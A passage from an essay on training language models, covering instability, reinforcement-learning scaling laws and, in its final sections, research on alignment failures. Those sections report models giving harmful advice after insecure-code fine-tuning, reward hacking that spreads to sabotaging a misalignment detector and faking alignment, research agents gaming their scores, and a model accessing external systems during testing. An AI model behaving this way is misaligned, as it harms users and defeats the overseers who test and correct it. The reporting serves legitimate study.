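Engineers first met this problem in very large models, where experiments are expensive. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small models by raising the learning rate. Remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones, including one that rescales the two lists of numbers before attention compares them. Without a theorem, the researchers extrapolated the growth of the scores from simple experiments and correctly predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a particular learning rate.

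Chen and colleagues explain that the scores for the next token can grow dangerously in the same way. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change its output. The gradients for the last layer cancel out across the vocabulary, which should keep the average score from drifting. But Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which breaks the cancellation and lets the average drift.

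The drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic, but computers often train language models in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. This format can distinguish scores of 1 and 1.5, which give the two tokens probabilities of 38% and 62% if there are no others. If both scores rise by 299, the computer rounds 300 and 300.5 to the same number, and the probabilities become equal.

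Chen and colleagues tested this by training models with 28 million parameters on about 28 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. The run with the least precise last layer diverged first, a mixed-precision run diverged later, and the run with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable, although its scores grew too. In another experiment, two models with 404 million parameters had nearly identical losses for most of training. Then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered, a failure Chen and colleagues call a time-bomb spike.

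Training the last layer with a simpler optimizer that preserves the cancellation prevented the failure. So did older remedies, such as z-loss, a penalty that Google introduced with PaLM to keep the scores near zero. Chen and colleagues found that all of these changes reduced the rounding error, which is good evidence for a shared cause. But they raised the learning rates and, in the time-bomb experiments, left out weight decay, although they say that using it delays the failure. The results don't show how often the failure happens in commercial runs.

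### Which failures a theory could have prevented

A theory of learning would not have prevented OPT-175B's hardware failures or revealed the bug in PyTorch. The engineers in the GPT-4 story did need theory for their 16-bit sum, but only the theory of how rounding errors accumulate, which mathematicians have understood for decades.

Predictable training makes such faults easier to notice, as Hestness and colleagues found when models departed from their power laws. The K2 team trained four of its models on the same 22 trillion tokens and scaled their hyperparameters together. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four loss curves nearly coincided, although the models differed almost tenfold in size. An engineer who knows that curve can suspect a fault as soon as a new run departs from it. However, the curve was found by measurement and would reveal a fault only after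 training had started.

If SemiAnalysis is right about Behemoth, Meta's mistakes came mostly from poor experimental practice. Its engineers could have tested chunked attention on long texts and removed features one at a time in small models. They could have worked out by logic alone that expert-choice routing uses information from later tokens, but not how much damage that would do. A theory that predicted how a design affects a model's abilities would have helped Meta, but nobody had one.

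Theorists have a stronger case with unstable dynamics. The account of drifting scores explains a failure that is hard to understand from the loss alone, and it suggests a remedy that takes little compute. Practice still came first, since Google was using z-loss in 2022, years before Chen and colleagues connected it to rounding error. LeCun had described this order of events in his reply to Rahimi.

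The K2 team's training runs also show how incomplete these explanations are. The team knew the published work on Adam's lag and set its learning rates by rules fitted to small models, but still had to roll back its largest model 40 times. Four of the models also used a new normalization method that mathematically limits how large any single value can get. The team says this greatly improved stability, but of the four, the 7-billion-parameter model had both the tightest limit, about 32 times the typical value, and by far the most rollbacks. Existing theory describes conditions under which training can become unstable, but engineers need to know whether and when a particular run will fail.

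A theory that could predict when training will become unstable would save some compute, though perhaps less than the number of spikes suggests. Automatic monitoring and frequent checkpoints already limit the compute lost to most spikes, and the largest known waste, Behemoth, probably came from decisions that better experiments would have corrected. Developers can also avoid spikes by choosing a lower learning rate, but this may slow the whole run. Training logs don't show any time lost this way, because nobody records how much faster the run could safely have gone.

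Time-bomb spikes could change this calculation. Developers now train many models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, and Chen and colleagues found that the scores grow more in longer runs. Engineers who monitored only the loss would notice nothing until most of the budget was gone, and by then the last healthy checkpoint might be from much earlier in the run. An explanation that led them to monitor the rounding error instead would be worth much more in such a run than in one that fails early.

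## Did reasoning models end the predictable recipe?

Scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that gained much of its skill in a later stage of training that those laws don't cover. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12%, and nobody could have predicted the improvement from a pretraining curve.

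### Rewarding answers that a program can check

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, but published little about the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and explained its training method. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, has it write several solutions, and uses a program to check each final answer. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. This method suits mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, and programming, where it can run the model's code on test cases.

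DeepSeek's method, GRPO, scores each solution against the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each problem. If 4 are correct and each gets a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which is why they start from a pretrained model.

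According to slides for a Stanford reinforcement learning course (2026), R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training. DeepSeek had not given it examples of long reasoning to copy.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts that 3.75% more compute lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, by about 0.2%. That may be right, but DeepSeek was rewarding correct answers, and the formula has no term for this kind of training or for how much the model writes before it answers. So o1 and R1 didn't refute the pretraining laws, but their developers had found a large gain in ability that those laws gave no reason to expect.

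### Compute spent on answering

Developers could already get more out of a finished model by having it solve a problem many times and taking the most common answer. In an example from the Stanford slides, this kind of voting raised the score of Google's Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%. The gains stopped before 100 attempts. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

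A longer chain of reasoning can help in such cases, because the model may find and correct its mistakes. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy on AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, both in training and when answering. *o1 a technical primer* contrasts the original scaling laws, which describe how predictions improve with more training compute, with these new ones, which describe how decisions improve with more compute at answering time.

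Voting also worked better after reinforcement learning. Voting among 64 attempts per problem raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, but raised GPT-4o's only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The GPT-4o figures come from the appendix to OpenAI's announcement, which gives a slightly lower starting score than the main text. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised o1's score to 93%.

The same gain in score takes a much larger increase in compute for reinforcement learning than for answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's charts. Spending 100 times as much compute on answering raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Spending 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so he estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.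 One reason reinforcement learning needs so much compute is that it may tell the model only whether thousands of tokens led to a right or wrong answer, while pretraining corrects the model at every token.

Even so, developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning without adding much compute, because they had used so little of it before. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that in July 2025 its Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had predicted that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon use up the available compute, and its growth would then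 slow to about fourfold a year.

Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that most further progress had to come from longer answers, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. His argument about cost is sound, but his estimates of how much improvement each kind of compute produces are rough. He took them from published charts, mostly of one exam and one company's models, and they hold only if training methods stay as inefficient as they were. Models have kept improving since he wrote, but companies rarely publish how much of the gain came from each kind of compute.

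### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, working largely at Meta, wanted to forecast reinforcement learning the way developers forecast pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The share of correct attempts, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

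R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the expected pass rate after that much training. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.7 and B = 1, the pass rate is 0.5 at C_mid, 0.6 at three times that compute and 0.66 at nine times. The first tripling adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 6, and a third would add less than 3. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.66 at only three times C_mid, but the ceiling would still be 0.7.

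The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and it predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 1, meaning a perfect score. Leaving out the results from before 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. The researchers estimated the margin of error for the ceiling at about 0.02, based on three repeats of a smaller run.

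They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Doing the last layer's arithmetic in 32 bits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding makes token probabilities differ slightly between the program that writes the solutions and the one that updates the model, and this mismatch disturbs training. Chen and colleagues traced late failures in pretraining to rounding in the same layer. But when Khatri and colleagues removed the 32-bit step from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, so the step's value depends on the rest of the recipe.

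Some methods that looked worse at first had higher ceilings. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues warned that small tests can mislead developers in the same way in pretraining. Estimating A and B early in a run partly solves this problem without a theory of why the ceilings differ, but it only works for methods that stay stable. Khatri and colleagues' initial method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many of the model's solutions exceeded the length limit.

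### Forecasting from the pretraining loss

Each of these curves applies to one pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied how pretraining affects the gains from reinforcement learning. They used chess because even small models can learn to play it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it got every move of a puzzle right.

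The pretraining loss was an excellent guide to the puzzle scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning they considered and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster afterwards. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in one law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the score that a model with that loss reaches after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref. The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, C. This gain depends on the number of parameters, N, and even more on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

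With this law and a formula like Chinchilla's for the pretraining loss, they could estimate how to divide a budget between the two stages. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. Outside chess, they trained versions of a billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and again the versions with lower loss did better after reinforcement learning.

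This is good evidence that developers of reasoning models still need the pretraining laws. But the case was favourable, because the games and the puzzles were both chess and the models shared a design. Patel and colleagues had found that loss on general web text was a much poorer guide to reasoning models from different families. Shen and colleagues also checked their law mainly by predicting runs of the sizes they had already trained. They describe the law as a local trend that breaks down when a model gets close to solving all the puzzles.

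### How far the forecasts reach

Their law is a straight line when the pass rate is plotted against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared a line of this kind with the S-curve. The numbers from the earlier example show why it is hard to choose between the two.

| Compute (multiples of C_mid) | Pass rate on the S-curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
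|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

A developer who had measured only the first three rows couldn't tell which law applied, and the forecasts for the last row differ by 11 points.

Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with real models. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The copy trained on both levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better. Forecasts held up well on mathematics tests but were less reliable for coding and planning. This was a harder test than the one by Khatri and colleagues, who had fitted their curves to problems from the same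 collections they trained on.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed a third form in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 models, the share of wrong answers fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent that grew with model size but levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters. A law fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the results of a 72-billion-parameter model, and the same form fitted Meta's Llama 3. Such a power law has no ceiling below a perfect score, which conflicts with Khatri and colleagues' longest run. The power law and Khatri's S-curve may each describe their own experiments well, because the two shapes can look alike over part of their range.

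The longest extrapolations come from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks from scratch in two game environments and tested their forecasts at 10 and 100 times the compute. The average game score was too irregular to forecast, so they used Elo, the rating system from chess. They had every pair of trained networks play the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, this means a network with ten times the compute of another would win about 80% of the levels. As in the dispute over emergent abilities, changing the measure made an irregular trend regular, but an Elo forecast only predicts how a network compares with others, not its score.

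| Forecast | Quantity predicted | How far researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's pretraining | Loss on private code | From models with as little as 1/10,000 of the compute |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate on mathematics problems | To 2 times the compute, and 2.8 times for a larger model |
| Tan and colleagues | Error rate on mathematics problems | To 2.25 times the number of parameters |
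| Cheng and colleagues | Scores in mathematics, coding and planning | To nearly 2 times the compute |
| Zheng and colleagues | Elo rating in two games | To 10 and 100 times the compute |

For language models, the new laws have a much shorter record than those for pretraining, where Kaplan and colleagues' trend held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million. They are also less general. Khatri and colleagues' law has to be refitted for each model and training set, and its ceiling depends partly on how hard the problems are. If the pass rate levels off at 0.65, a developer may still get further gains from reinforcement learning by switching to other problems or a better method, but can't use the old curve to predict them.

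Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has a scaling law. In one of their games, the best model size didn't always increase with compute, even though the overall trend was smooth. They write that reinforcement learning "has yet to find" a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Pretraining on varied text improves many abilities at once. If reinforcement learning improves only the skills it rewards, developers will need checkable problems for every skill they want, and perhaps a separate scaling law for each.

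Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer. Their models improved on mathematics tests from easy to very hard, but hardly improved on coding and science, and the larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports limited gains outside mathematics, although reinforcement learning damaged other skills less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples.

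*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. After pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained only on puzzles, yet the share of hard olympiad problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This training included no mathematics, so the gain can't come from practising it. But the training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

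These results may be compatible, because Tan and colleagues measured transfer from mathematics to other domains, while the puzzle experiment measured transfer to mathematics. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics after reinforcement learning in any of four domains, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. Pretraining may have given such models mathematical skills that almost any practice in reasoning brings out. If so, gains in mathematics would be a poor guide to how well the training transfers in general.

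The starting model matters too. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it already knows more often. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025, because the original model could match or beat the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

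1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model would almost certainly solve both before training, but it can solve only the first afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move.

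Neither study settles whether any of this was new to the model. Cheng and colleagues report that 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16, so many of these strategies may have been rare rather than absent.

They also offer a mathematical theory in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it chooses each strategy. Training on one kind of problem helps with another if both need the same strategies, and hurts if it suppresses a strategy the other needs. The theory fits the mixed results on transfer, though they designed it partly to do so.

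The same theory gives a reason for the shape of the learning curve. In the simplest case, with one good strategy and one bad one, the probability p of choosing the good one grows at a rate proportional to

p²(1 − p)²

Learning is about eight times slower at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.5, because the model rarely tries the good strategy and so rarely earns a reward. It is equally slow at p = 0.9, where few failures remain to learn from. Cheng and colleagues prove that both the S-curve and the straight line approximate this kind of learning over a limited range. Their proof assumes a single training problem and a model whose skill at carrying out strategies has stopped changing. It doesn't predict the S-curve's ceiling or steepness, and it came a year after Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to experiments.

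### A new recipe or a lost guide?

On one reading, reasoning models are another success for the empirical method. DeepSeek developed R1 by training models and checking their answers, without first deriving the result from a theory of learning. Within about a year of o1, researchers had fitted curves to reinforcement learning results and used them to choose between methods. The explanation came last, as LeCun had said it usually does. The old scaling laws were also still partly useful, since a lower pretraining loss still led to better results after reinforcement learning in chess and in the mathematics check.

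The other reading is that the field lost the one forecast it could rely on. The reception of GPT-4.5 suggested that lower loss alone had become harder to sell, and Sutskever described the new period as an "age of research" rather than scaling. Khatri and colleagues, who have done as much as anyone to make reinforcement learning predictable, call its methodology "more art than science". Developers were spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, where forecasts for language models had been confirmed at only two or three times the compute used to fit them, mostly in mathematics.

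I think the first reading is right about how progress happened, and the second is right about planning. The pretraining laws never predicted reasoning ability, so developers did not lose a forecast of it when reasoning models arrived. But reasoning models did make the pretraining loss a smaller part of what a developer needs to know. By late 2026, developers could forecast fairly well how a stable training run on mathematics problems would go if it continued for twice as long. They still had to experiment to choose which problems to train on next and to find out which other skills would improve or suffer.

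## Do alignment failures make understanding more urgent?

Training a model on one kind of task can improve or damage its other skills. It can also change the advice the model gives and the actions it takes, sometimes in ways its developers did not intend. People often argue for understanding neural networks better because such failures become more dangerous as models become more capable.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that developers can't predict how a language model will behave in new situations, or rule out that it will do harm, because nobody writes its rules by hand. They can test it, but he thinks tests are least reliable for deception, one of the failures that worry him most. He compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

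A model's failures clearly do more damage when it is more capable and has more freedom to act, but developers may not have to look inside the model to foresee or detect them. Amodei admitted that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use, only artificial experiments and theoretical arguments that some people find laughable. He also acknowledged that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

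eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The new safeguards included tighter limits on network access and permissions, which restrict what a model can reach whether or not anyone knows why it tried to gain access.

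### Bad code and bad advice

The best evidence that developers can't foresee failures came from an accident. In 2024, Owain Evans, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying how well language models can describe their own tendencies. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each a programming request followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples marked the code as insecure. The model gave its code a reasonable 15 when they asked it to rate the code's security from 1 to 100, but it gave itself 40 when they asked it to rate its own alignment.

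Betley and colleagues then asked the model ordinary questions. When asked what to do about a tiresome husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. In other answers it praised the Nazis and recommended enslaving humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader misbehaviour. They published the result in February 2025, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) covered its appearance in *Nature* in January 2026.

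The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never did. After the same training, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

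Evans took these results as a sign that larger models may be more vulnerable, which would support the argument that the danger grows with scale. But the models differ in more than size, and there are too few of them to establish a trend.

In a control experiment, the user's request explained that the insecure code was for a security course. Fine-tuning on the same code then produced hardly any broad misbehaviour on the standard questions, so the apparent intent mattered more than the code itself. There was no test for this because nobody had thought that training on insecure code could cause broad misbehaviour.

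### How predictable was it?

Several groups have since argued that researchers could have predicted at least part of the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fed harmful training examples and 822 unrelated test prompts to models that they had not yet fine-tuned. For each text they recorded the activations, the list of numbers inside the network partway through its calculation. They then measured how far each test prompt was from the average of the training examples:

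distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two lists)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

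A developer could use this method to decide which questions to test after fine-tuning. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues reported the best layer of each network, although they found the same pattern across many layers. More importantly, the method ranks prompts by how badly a model will answer them, which helps only if someone already suspects that the training data are harmful, and Betley's team could not have used it to learn that insecure code was worth suspecting.

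Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offered an explanation based on the model's internals in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the 1,000 whose activity had grown most to see how the model's behavior changed.

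One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They think a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious one more active. This would explain why the apparent intent of the code mattered.

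Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a similar idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He found a small set of directions in its activations that separated reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. But blocking prevented the misalignment by keeping the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original control result in the model's answers, since training on code with an educational purpose produced at least as much misbehaviour as training on insecure code.

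Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. Models instructed to act evil misbehaved regardless of distance, unlike the fine-tuned models. They also looked for a common "misalignment direction" in the activations of models fine-tuned on different datasets. Two kinds of bad advice gave similar directions, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more.

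Other researchers doubt how much there is to explain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of the coherent answers then counted as misaligned, about the same share as in some experiments with deliberately harmful data. Some of the low rates in this literature may therefore reflect general disruption from fine-tuning rather than anything like malice, though that doesn't explain GPT-4o's 20% rate well.

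Eighteen months after the discovery, researchers could produce the failure at will, suppress it and partly predict where it would appear, but they still disagreed about what it was. Before the discovery, the most useful understanding would have been a theory of what a model learns from a given set of examples. Researchers used interpretability to explain the failure only after someone had seen the bad answers.

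### Learning to cheat

Few developers would knowingly fine-tune a model on insecure code, but many train models by reinforcement learning on programming problems. A model can sometimes pass the tests by a trick, such as making the program exit before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on training tasks can lead to much worse behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with exploitable loopholes, and the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked a model to help with code for the study itself, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

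This is more worrying than the insecure-code result because the training method is close to what companies use. However, the researchers gave the models hints about the loopholes, so we can't infer from the study how often ordinary training has this effect. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

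Anthropic's researchers found that the most reliable remedy was to add a line to the training prompts saying that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour. As in the control with the security course, the same action had a different effect when the prompt presented it as acceptable.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result and the remedy in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. They then tried a seemingly natural extension of the remedy. They left the prompts unchanged and first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find security holes.

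This seemed to work by every behavioural test. The model described reward hacking favourably, kept doing so when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning it became more misaligned than a model that had not been given the documents. On a scale where 1 is worst, runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36, and runs with them scored 0.37 to 0.55.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. When they used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, later training brought out those views. So the same technique can steer a model in one case and backfire in another, and questioning the model beforehand did not reveal which would happen. They also cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which inoculation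 prompting had no measurable benefit.

Ordinary engineering could have prevented much of this. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their training problems, the models didn't learn to cheat and misalignment stayed low. Developers who check their training tasks more carefully need less theory. But they are unlikely to find every loophole in thousands of tasks. With a theory of how models generalize what they learn, they would know which of the remaining ones to worry about.

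### Fixing failures by experiment

Engineers can reply that they don't need to explain a failure to fix it, as long as they can measure it and make enough attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) strongly supports this view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working mainly at Anthropic, used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

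For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw its score on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code. The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

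The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that help on every test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is 20%. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. For each failure, the model trained with the top method also scored better than the original on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated situations. These checks matter because an agent could train a model to pass particular tests without changing its wider behaviour. When the agents had only one test to optimize,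 the improvement did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, since they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts while the researchers could not revise their ideas. But the result is impressive for a system that costs about $4 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

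In a more realistic trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best solution used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The agents reduced some failures without eliminating them. On flattery, for instance, the runs that Chen and colleagues used to study their system closed less than a third of the gap. The agents also drew on earlier understanding. Many of their methods against disguised harmful requests edited a "refusal direction" that interpretability researchers had found in language models, and flattery scores were lower in a run without the literature review. Even so, the agents needed no general theory of why the models misbehaved, and most failures that worry users today are common enough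 to measure.

The agents also need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found that they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that future agents might hide cheating better.

The main limit, which Chen and colleagues state themselves, is that the agents have no test to optimize if a failure is unknown or very rare. Emergent misalignment, for example, was unknown until Betley's team came across it.

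### Failures that tests miss

An apparently successful fix can be misleading, even for a known failure. Emergent misalignment at first looked easy to fix. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 200 harmless examples, and the misbehaviour disappeared from their tests. Mixing harmless examples into the original training data also seemed to work.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that these cures can leave the problem in place. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the standard eight questions both in the usual way and with an added instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code, as in the insecure examples.

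| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who relied on the usual questions would have approved a version of GPT-4o that misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers in the other format. Some misbehaviour remained in that format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training mix, or after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations. In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave harmless answers about boredom on a road trip but harmful ones about boredom on a fishing trip.

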